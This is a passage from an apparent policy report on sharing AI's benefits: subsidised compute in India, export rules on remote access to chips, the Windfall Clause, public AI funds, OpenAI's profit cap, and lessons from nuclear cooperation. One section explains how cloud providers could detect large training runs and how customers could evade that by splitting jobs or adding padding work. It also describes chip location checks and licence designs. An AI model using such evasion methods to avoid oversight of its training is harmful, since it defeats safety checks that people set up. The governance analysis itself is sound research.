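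Most compute sharing therefore happens within countries. The United States, Britain and the European Union all fund computing facilities for their own researchers, which Dennis and colleagues think may reinforce global inequality. India, the summit's host, also runs its own scheme.

### India's subsidised chips

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about ₹10,372 crore, or just over $1 billion, and began with a target of 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. Private cloud companies such as Jio and Tata Communications run the machines and offer them through a public portal, and the government pays part of the bill.

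The Indian government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that the average bid was ₹115 per chip per hour. It would pay up to 40% of the cost for eligible users, who include universities, start-ups, small businesses and public bodies. With the full subsidy, a user would pay about ₹69. The minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the world market rate at about ₹259, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026) reports that subsidised rates ran from roughly ₹65 to ₹92 ($0.67 to $0.95) by mid-2026.

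Some of the chips cost far more than the advertised price. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users*, an official guide, lists a machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips at about ₹3,175 an hour in March 2026, or ₹397 per chip. Even if the state paid 40%, the user would pay about ₹238, close to the world rate the minister had quoted for comparison.

Price has not been the only obstacle. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reported in February that the portal offered around 40,000 GPUs, but only 15,114 were in use and it had just over 300 users. The Indian think tank suspects that bureaucracy is delaying access. Applicants must log in with a government digital identity, submit documents for verification and wait for officials to approve each request. Start-ups also need official recognition and a record of AI work.

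The government has responded mainly by buying more capacity, with plans for another 25,000 chips and a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. If approval is the bottleneck, more chips will not help much. Some vetting is still necessary, because it would let a provider refuse a dangerous project. India's published steps check who the applicants are and whether they qualify for a subsidy, but a safety review would also have to assess what the finished model could do.

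### Chips, rented machines and ready-made platforms

Compute is unusual among the things that people share to spread AI development, because a provider can measure it exactly, in chips and hours. The provider can grant it for a stated project, increase it if the work goes well and stop it if something goes wrong. Dennis and colleagues add that compute is flexible. A recipient can use it to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application. This flexibility is also dangerous, because the chips that train a crop-disease model could train a model to break into computers.

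Someone who trains a model on borrowed machines and downloads the weights can keep using the model elsewhere after the provider cuts off access. A provider that wants to prevent a dangerous model therefore has to notice it during training.

How much a provider can notice depends on how it shares the compute. There are three main ways.

| What the recipient gets | What the provider can see | What the provider can stop |
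|---|---|---|
| Chips, delivered to the recipient's own building | Very little after delivery | Repairs, software updates and the next shipment |
| Raw cloud machines, on which customers install their own software | Who the customer is, how many chips run and for how long, and how much data moves between them; usually not the code or data | The whole account, or any use above a set number of chips |
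| A ready-made platform, with the provider's tools and models already installed | Potentially also which model the customer is training and on what examples | A single training job, model or dataset |

Recipients have reason to prefer housing the chips themselves, since nobody can then switch them off from abroad. But they must also find electricity, cooling and engineers, and the chips age. Countries that lead in AI will also often be unwilling to give chips to other governments. Direct access to the machines suits skilled teams that want to try new kinds of model. Platforms suit people who would rather build an application than manage servers, and they let a provider inspect the training data for material such as dangerous virology, as companies that offer fine-tuning can. But recipients that use a platform are less independent, because they can do only what it allows.

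The size of the grant matters as much as its form. OpenAI used an estimated $78 million of compute to train GPT-4, and Google used $191 million for Gemini Ultra, so no university will secretly train such a model on a small subsidy. Adapting a published model is much cheaper, as Alpaca showed. A limit on the number of chips can therefore keep a recipient from building a leading model, but not from removing a downloaded model's refusals.

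### Workload checks and controls built into chips

A cloud company can learn something about a customer's work without reading it. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging large amounts of data. A finished model answering questions can run on smaller groups of chips, and demand varies with the time of day. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could use these patterns, together with billing records, to recognise very large training runs. The company could then ask the customer for safety tests before the training continues.

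The method has gaps, since a customer can spread a job over several companies or add irrelevant work to disguise it. The pattern also shows how big a training run is but not what the model is for, so a weather model and a hacking model could look alike. Checking customers' identities is a more mature practice. In January 2026 the US government made such checks a condition of some chip exports, in a rule published in the Federal Register. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent laboratory must also test each shipment.

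Controls built into the chips could extend some of this oversight to hardware the provider no longer holds. Location checks are the closest to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate which country a chip is in.

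Most stronger controls are still only designs. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, describes two. In one, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, which the regulator or manufacturer must renew. In the other, a chip can exchange data at full speed only with a small fixed group of other chips, to prevent anyone from combining many groups into a machine for training a leading model. Both must resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. Nvidia has publicly opposed remote "kill switches", arguing that hackers could exploit them.

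A licence of this kind would make giving chips away less risky, since the giver could still withdraw them. But it would also remove much of the reason for wanting to own them, because a government that fears being cut off by a foreign cloud company would face the same risk with these chips.

### Skills, data and know-how

A donor cannot take back what an engineer has learned. India is supporting 500 doctoral researchers and 5,000 postgraduates in AI, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Nobody can later restrict their skills to approved projects. Most of what they learn is general, so training that helps a hospital is hard to separate from training that helps a weapons programme.

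A recipient country can still lose the skills if the people it trains move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Leading companies pay top researchers more than $1 million a year. Without good local jobs, a training programme may supply workers to the companies that already dominate the field, so Dennis and colleagues want donors to pay for both training and jobs. They mention a laboratory in Nairobi for entrepreneurs who build AI services, part of a $1 billion project by Microsoft and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi.

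Data is just as hard to recall once people have copied it, but the risk depends on its content. Aya, a project of the company Cohere, collected examples in dozens of under-represented languages, and an attacker would probably gain little from them. A dataset on dangerous viruses would need restricted access. AIKosh, the Indian government's platform, had 7,541 datasets and 273 models by February 2026. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that other countries could treat datasets, models and programming interfaces as public infrastructure, as India did with its digital payment system.

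Knowledge of how to train models is the most sensitive of these resources. A method that trains an equally good model with half the compute is as useful as doubling the number of chips, and it helps everyone who learns it, including competitors and people no cloud company would accept as customers. Leading developers publish less about their training methods than they used to, for commercial reasons. A cautious donor could still teach people to adapt and test models while withholding the newest methods for building them.

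### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026 the US government adopted the opposite policy, at least towards China. American export controls already limited shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to close that gap.

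The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Data centres that work as one system count together. Those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

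In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the government says it aims to hinder the training of advanced models. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The rule also affects countries that are not under embargo. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks chips sent there are more likely to end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports. A Brazilian university that wants chips for a national computing centre may therefore have to wait for US permission, while an American cloud company in the same city does not. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips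 in overseas data centres*, adds that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions. Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and the United States had all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration nine months earlier.

Some evidence suggests that rented compute affects how capabilities spread. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented compute. Because Moonshot publishes its weights, slower releases would give defenders everywhere more time. But like the proposed bans on Chinese models, the rule depends on where a company is based, and it leaves customers below the threshold with ample compute to modify models that are already public.

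### Whether countries without compute stay dependent

The main argument for sharing compute and skills, even though giving money or subscriptions would be simpler and safer, is that it reduces dependency. If hospitals, banks and ministries rely on AI, whoever controls the systems can demand concessions, as oil suppliers have done. A country without its own experts will also struggle to regulate systems built by foreign companies. Money does not solve these problems if the country can only spend it on a foreign service. The loss of Claude Fable in June 2026 is a recent example of the risks of dependency.

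*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) applies the same reasoning to middle-sized powers. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. According to the Paris Peace Forum's summary, everyone else must either adopt foreign systems and risk coercion, or do without them and fall behind. The report proposes that these "bridge powers" pool chips, data and researchers to build leading models together. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This overstates the available talent, because it includes people who have emigrated to work for American companies. A successful project would also add another competitor at the frontier, with the risks of racing that Dennis and colleagues describe.

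Sharing compute can create dependency too. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state might go back on its commitments, which could leave a country that had planned around the promised help worse off than if it had never had any. Conditions attached to the compute can also keep a recipient dependent, for example by requiring it to use one company's cloud or agree not to develop competing models.

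Even India's scheme depends on foreign suppliers and on export rules that India doesn't set. TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* quotes an official statement that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". The abandoned American rule of January 2025 on exporting model weights would also have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including India, could import. The US government formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

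Almost no country can be fully self-sufficient, because single companies dominate several steps in making advanced chips. One of the essays collected by Singh and colleagues recommends that India instead seek bargaining power by becoming important at some stage of the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors. Other countries would find it harder to cut India off if they also depended on it. This is more realistic for India than for Malawi, which has no comparable industry to build on. Smaller countries might benefit more from a regional pool of compute with several suppliers, a long contract and a notice period before anyone can withdraw. Together with an open-weight model that they own, this would keep essential services running through a dispute, though not with the most advanced models.

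### Whether markets will spread AI anyway

Another objection is that benefit sharing may be redundant. Software crosses borders more easily than machinery, and companies want customers in countries with growing populations and incomes. By January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most of the world, and the price of a given level of performance has since fallen steeply. On this view, a donor who subsidises subscriptions is paying for something that people would soon get anyway.

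The objection is strong where the aim is ordinary use by people who are already online. It is much weaker where the aim is self-determination, because companies sell the use of a model, not control over it, and the cheapest service may make a country most dependent. Markets also don't reach everyone. In January 2025, for example, the providers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all excluded Iran and Syria.

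A third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and they are unevenly spread. Dennis and colleagues report that around 90% of people in Europe and the Americas were online, compared with 37% in sub-Saharan Africa in 2023. One study of sub-Saharan Africa found that 47% of people in cities had access, compared with only 12% in rural areas. Women in the region were 37% less likely than men to use mobile internet. Companies have little reason to build networks for people who can't pay much.

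But the same figures count against making chips the first priority. The New Delhi Declaration calls affordable connectivity a prerequisite for using AI. A government with a limited budget might reach more people by building mobile masts and electricity lines than by subsidising GPUs, particularly if more than half of the GPUs would stand idle, as happened in India in February.

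## The Windfall Clause: sharing the money

Money can reach a country that has no chips, engineers or broadband, but somebody has to be rich enough to pay it and obliged to do so. A company that has just made a fortune has little reason to take on that obligation. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes asking AI companies to commit earlier, while nobody knows which of them, if any, will make a fortune.

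Under the Windfall Clause, a company would sign a contract to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous relative to the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as yearly pre-tax profits of at least about 1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. They consider such profits unlikely but not implausible. Independent bodies called distributors would receive the money and spend it to benefit humanity, for example by supporting people who had lost their work to AI.

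### What a company would owe

The payments work like an income tax with rising rates. The company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of any between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above 10%. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these brackets as an illustration and calculate what a company would owe if its profits equalled 2% of world output.

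| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Size of the slice | Rate | Owed, as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.009% |
| 1% to 2% | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Total | 2% | | 0.209% |

The company would give away 0.209 ÷ 2, or about 10%, of its profits. A company with profits equal to exactly 1% of world output would give away less than 1% of its profits. Because each rate applies only to its own slice of profits, a company never ends up with less by earning more.

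Even a huge payment under the Windfall Clause would give each recipient only a modest sum. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would owe $488 billion for that year, which is about $49 each if divided equally among 10 billion people, or $488 each if it all went to the poorest billion. Spending the money on health programmes might do more good than handing out cash, since the charity evaluator GiveWell rates malaria prevention and some other health programmes as more cost-effective than cash grants.

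### Why the company has to sign early

The clause is cheap to sign only while a windfall looks remote. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of owing the $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. If the company discounted future money by 10% a year, the promise would cost it about $650 million in 2019, some 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might recruit idealistic engineers more easily and face less pressure for new taxes or nationalisation.

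The clause's low expected cost also supports the legal case for it. Directors of an American company must act in its interests, and courts judge a decision by its expected cost when the directors made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that later earned him more than $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for a small company if anyone had known the outcome.

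But the estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. If a company thought it had a 10% chance of a windfall and expected it 25 years sooner, the same yearly payment would cost it about 140 times as much, or $90 billion. Directors would find that much harder to justify to shareholders. AI has advanced quickly since 2020, so it may already be too late for the leading companies to sign cheaply, and none of them seems to have done so.

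A signed clause could still fail. The contract could cover every subsidiary to stop a company from avoiding payment by moving profits around the group. But a company that earns 2% of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth, and O'Keefe and colleagues admit that it might find a loophole, outspend the distributors in court or corrupt the officials responsible for enforcing the contract. Investors might also prefer rivals that had not signed, which would favour the least generous company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying in non-voting shares to reduce that problem, but say they are not very confident that companies should adopt the clause at all.

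### Taxes, aid and a global fund

Governments could instead tax the profits. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that a tax passed by an elected legislature is often more legitimate than a company's gift, and they would accept a well-designed global tax in place of the clause. But they object that taxes mostly benefit people in the country that collects them. Foreign aid can send some of the money abroad, but few rich countries exceed the UN's target for it.

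Companies also move profits to avoid tax. Chiocchetti and Moreau-Kastler (2025) found in *The Global Allocation of Extractive Windfalls* that multinational oil, gas and mining companies report a third of their profits in countries where they extract nothing. In a policy brief on the same research (2025), they warn that the global minimum tax may not be enough to protect the producing countries' revenue, and that special taxes on windfalls need strong safeguards against avoidance. A tax on AI windfalls would probably be harder to collect than one on oil, because an AI company can assign its most valuable property, its software, to a subsidiary in another country, while an oilfield can't be moved.

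A global fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to everyone. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss one version, the Sovereign Automation Fund, which would also give each person votes that they could not sell. The fund would start paying as soon as the companies paid dividends, so people would learn early whether the promise to share the money was real. However, the fund could share profits much more easily than control over decisions. Buying large stakes would be extremely expensive, and company boards can resist. They commonly use a "poison pill", which makes it ruinous for an unwelcome buyer to hold more than 10% or 15% of the shares. At some companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, the founders' special shares rule out outside control altogether.

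### The American proposals of 2026

A government can also take shares as a tax instead of buying them. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, proposed this in June 2026 in the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, which they would pay in shares to a new public fund. According to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026), the fund would be worth around $7 trillion and would start by paying a yearly dividend of 5%, or about $1,000 for everyone in the United States. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) adds that some money would go to housing and other public needs.

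The figures are consistent, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 350 million people. But it isn't clear that the companies could pay that much. The fund would own half of each company, so for it to receive $350 billion a year in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. Otherwise the fund would have to sell shares, which it could do indefinitely only if their price kept rising.

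The bill would share power as well as money, as the two are usually distinguished, because an independent commission would run the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the American people. But it would share power only with Americans, and people in other countries, whose writing also helped to train the models, would receive nothing.

The campaign group MoveOn is collecting signatures for the bill through *Tell Congress*. The bill was still only a proposal in October, and Cameron (2026) opposes it in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. Sanders points to more than 100 existing sovereign wealth funds, including Norway's and Alaska's. Cameron replies that Silicon Valley companies are very different from the industries that pay for such funds. Cameron also sees possible common ground with President Trump, whose government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and notes that OpenAI and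 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, have published their own ideas for managing AI's economic effects.

### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes ordinary share ownership instead of a gift or a tax. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able enough to transform the whole economy, under government safety rules and sell shares to people, pension funds and governments worldwide. A single foreign country might be allowed to own up to 20%. The host government, probably the American one, would promise not to nationalise the company or impose confiscatory taxes, a promise that Sanders's bill would break.

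Bostrom's main comparison is with a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people from ownership even if every American had an equal share. He measures this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone owns the same) to 1 (one person owns everything). The nationalised project would have a coefficient of about 0.96, whereas he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. Taxes on the companies and their shareholders would spread some of the money further.

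This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a national project would be more equal. But both scores are close to the maximum, and people with no savings cannot buy shares. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them, but the scheme would then need a donor, as the Windfall Clause does.

Some sharing of the money may happen without the clause. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI had filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, which would let far more people buy its shares.

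### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI, which began as a non-profit organisation, promised to share future profits when it set up a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap would go to the non-profit. O'Keefe and colleagues, whose research OpenAI helped to fund, cited this as a precedent for their clause.

In October 2025, before any investor had reached the cap, OpenAI replaced it with ordinary shares, which have no limit on returns. The commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to consider a public mission as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports. It also received about 26% of the company and the right to more shares.

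Whether the public lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Leaving aside staff shares and the foundation's extra rights, suppose that the capped investors together could have taken at most $1 trillion.

| Total value to share out | Foundation's part under the cap | Foundation's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
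| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The foundation is better off with shares if OpenAI does moderately well, but much worse off if OpenAI makes an enormous fortune. The 2025 change therefore gave up most of the public's claim in the situation that the cap, like the Windfall Clause, was meant for.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. At the end of 2025 the foundation still held about $140.2 billion in shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, more than the assets of Harvard University or the Gates Foundation. It gave away $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its holdings. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it has since approved $1 billion in grants, over the most recent eight months of 2026, and paid out several hundred million. The full $1 billion is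 only 0.6% of its wealth at the end of 2025. American private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion, but its legal form exempts it. In its defence, shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, and the foundation was still hiring its staff this year.

The broken cap is a warning about the Windfall Clause, but the two promises are legally different. The cap was part of OpenAI's structure, which it could renegotiate with its investors and the state officials who oversee charities. A Windfall Clause would be a contract with outside distributors, who could sue to enforce it. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would treat it as a binding pledge to charity and would be reluctant to cancel it at a shareholder's request. The distributors would need to be independent of the company and have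 enough money for a long lawsuit. Otherwise, they might accept a smaller share, as OpenAI's non-profit did.

OpenAI would not owe anything under the clause yet. It would start paying only when its profits passed 0.1% of world output, a threshold that is now more than $110 billion, and EconoTimes puts its revenue at about $50 billion a year.

### What people could buy with the money

People could spend a cash payment on using or training a model, but this adds almost no danger from individuals, because misuse is already cheap. Sanders's $1,000 dividend would pay for more than 20 network attacks like those that cost $42 each in the British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but few people who want to attack a company lack $42. Δp, the added chance of success in the formula for marginal risk, therefore hardly changes. A household could not come close to training a leading model with its dividends, since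 the compute for GPT-4 alone would take the whole dividend of about 78,000 people.

If distributors instead divided the $488 billion by population and paid it to governments, a country of 50 million people would receive about $2.4 billion a year, enough to fund a serious national AI programme or buy many missiles. Restricting the money to clinics and schools would help only partly, because a government that no longer has to pay for its own clinics can spend the savings on weapons. Nobody has measured this effect for AI money. Its size would depend on whether the country could also buy advanced chips, which American export rules make difficult for some countries.

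Paying citizens directly is safer. Their government can tax some of the money back, but it has to do so openly and against their wishes.

### Who controls the payments

A ruler who doesn't depend on the public for income needs its consent less. The best evidence comes from oil. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years later, 33 had become more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers.

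If losing oil money makes a government more democratic, gaining AI money could make one less democratic. But oil income usually goes straight to the state, while an AI dividend can go to citizens by a fixed rule. Oil production also falls slowly, and much else changes in the meantime, so lost oil income may not explain the whole improvement in democracy. Large payments to an authoritarian government would probably do noticeable political harm, and much less if the same sum were paid to individuals.

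A rule for sharing money can also be changed. Since 1982, Alaska has paid most of its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund. In 2016 the governor roughly halved that year's payment to help with a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut, even though Alaska is a functioning democracy and the dividend was very popular. People who lived entirely on such a payment would be in a much weaker position than Alaskans, most of whom also had jobs.

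### A stake in faster development

Shares in AI companies give their owners a reason to want those companies to grow quickly. Bostrom counts this as an advantage because investors around the world would defend the companies against nationalisation. The same investors might also oppose a safety rule that delayed a company's next product.

Suppose such a rule reduced the value of AI shares by 10%. Each American's part of Sanders's fund would fall from about $20,000 to $18,000, and the yearly dividend from $1,000 to $900. Most people would probably accept that if they thought the danger was real. The OpenAI Foundation would lose almost $17 billion, and it controls the company that would have to slow down. Sanders's commission would have a similar conflict of interest, since it would both pay dividends from AI profits and decide when to restrain the companies that earn them.

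No direct evidence shows whether public stakes in AI make people favour faster development. In 1999 more than 80% of Alaskan voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, which hints that recipients defend their payments. But a dividend can also reduce the pressure to hurry. Bostrom argues that if China owned part of an American AI company, it would share in the profits without having to win the race. He concedes that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own programmes today, though owning shares might make those programmes somewhat less urgent.

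These two effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. The easiest way to control the risk is to ensure that the people who collect the dividends do not also decide what is safe. Non-voting shares, which O'Keefe and colleagues recommend for other reasons, would partly achieve this.

### When nobody needs people's work

A serious objection to living on transfers is that people would lose bargaining power. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), drawing on the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich states to neglect their people. Governments and companies invest in education, health and infrastructure partly because they need productive workers and the taxes those workers pay. If AI did the work, they would lose that reason to invest. People could no longer win concessions by going on strike, and a government funded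 by AI companies would not depend on people's taxes, so their income would continue only as long as somebody powerful was willing to pay it.

The findings on oil support part of this argument, since governments became more democratic as their oil income fell. They also suggest that the harm is not inevitable. Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and it built a fund worth more than $1 trillion that is still accountable to an elected parliament. Norway's example supports settling the rules before the money arrives, as the Windfall Clause tries to do. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, and no country has yet shown that democracy can survive without that need.

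Another reply is that people should own shares instead of receiving an allowance. Governments find it harder to confiscate property than to cut a benefit, and shares can come with votes. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their clause leaves control of advanced AI in private hands, whereas the Sovereign Automation Fund would at least give everyone a vote. But property rights depend on courts and police, so shares would protect nobody if AI systems loyal to a few people did the work of officials and soldiers.

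People would lose their bargaining power even without the transfers, because employers would no longer need their work. During a gradual transition, a dividend could even increase workers' bargaining power, because someone with another source of income can turn down a bad job or afford a longer strike.

Instead of relying on payments, Drago and Laine want AI that makes people more productive rather than replacing them, stronger democratic institutions, and AI systems spread widely enough that ordinary people own and control some of them. Spreading AI systems this widely would spread dangerous capabilities if the systems were powerful enough to matter. It may also restore less bargaining power than they hope, because a person with a copy of a good model would still be competing against companies that run the same model on a million chips.

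## Atoms for Peace: sharing a technology in return for restraint

Countries that want a share of a technology can offer the leading states something in return, rather than rely on gifts or taxes. In the best-documented bargain of this kind, most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the leading nuclear states promised to help them develop nuclear energy with reactors, fuel and training. Some proposals for sharing AI copy this arrangement. Researchers have decades of data on how often the nuclear help contributed to a bomb.

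### From Eisenhower's speech to the treaty

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. He said they would then be serving "the needs rather than the fears of mankind" (quoted in the National Research Council's *Proliferation Risk in Nuclear Fuel Cycles*, 2011). Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors (small reactors for experiments and making radioactive materials). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, gives technical help and inspects nuclear sites, but it never became the large uranium bank that Eisenhower had imagined.

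Suppliers gave this help more for strategic reasons, such as strengthening an ally, than to reward restraint. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 nuclear agreements between pairs of countries and found that strategic motives explained them much better than a wish to prevent proliferation. Some of the help was also careless. According to New Paradigms Forum's *The Promise and Responsibilities of Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy*, cooperation programmes built research reactors around the world that ran on uranium usable, or nearly usable, in a bomb.

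The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made help with peaceful nuclear technology part of a formal bargain. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections, known as safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to sharing equipment and knowledge for this purpose. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

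Safeguards work like an audit. A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where. IAEA inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They aim to notice if about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. They cannot stop a government from taking the material, but an early warning gives other countries time to respond. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed a secret programme in Iraq, the agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites in countries that accept those powers.

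The weak point is that the technology used to make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to contain a few per cent uranium-235, the type that splits easily. The same technology can enrich it to the roughly 90% that a bomb needs. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel, which can go into new fuel or a weapon. The treaty lets members own both kinds of plant under inspection. Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that some critics call this a "giant loophole". A member can also leave at three months' notice and keep what it has learned. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

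### India's test in 1974

India never signed the treaty. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised to use them for peaceful purposes, but the suppliers did not insist on international inspections. India then built a plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device made with that plutonium. It called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive", which let India argue that it had kept its promise.

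Suppliers tightened their rules after India's test, though this did not take back India's plutonium or expertise. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, the test led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, and helped bring about a stricter American export law in 1978. That law required customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, not just the ones that American companies had supplied. The other suppliers adopted the same condition in 1992.

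The United States also set aside the stricter rules when its interests changed. In 2005 it agreed to resume nuclear trade with India, which had openly tested weapons and still had not signed the treaty. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), Fuhrmann explains that Washington wanted India's help in balancing China's growing power.

### Whether peaceful help leads to weapons

India might have been an exception, so Fuhrmann tested the link more widely in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. The link held even for help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Fuhrmann argues that the help creates experts and a bureaucracy, which make a bomb easier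 to build if the government later feels threatened.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), a study of technical assistance from the IAEA. Countries that received help with the fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to handling used fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The IAEA may therefore have helped some governments pursue the kind of weapons work that its inspections are meant to detect.

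Weapons programmes are rare, so an increase in their likelihood can sound more alarming than it is. Miller's data for 1954 to 2000 imply about 15 new programmes in some 6,200 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year), or 0.24% a year. If help tripled this rate, a country's chance of starting a programme within 30 years would rise from about 7% to about 20%, so most recipients would still not start one in that time.

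Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) published replies to Fuhrmann's conclusion in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own research links proliferation more narrowly to "sensitive" assistance, meaning enrichment or reprocessing technology, or bomb designs. Miller objects that agreements are a poor measure of a nuclear industry, because more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor.

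Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Fuhrmann's dissertation found that countries already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive nuclear technology. Researchers studying when weapons programmes begin can exclude those countries, but they cannot easily identify governments that asked for a reactor because they were secretly considering a bomb.

Miller compared countries that had a power reactor operating or under construction with countries that had none. The countries and years covered vary from row to row.

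| | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of starting a weapons programme | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| The same, counting only reactors already operating | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Countries that sought a bomb and got one | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
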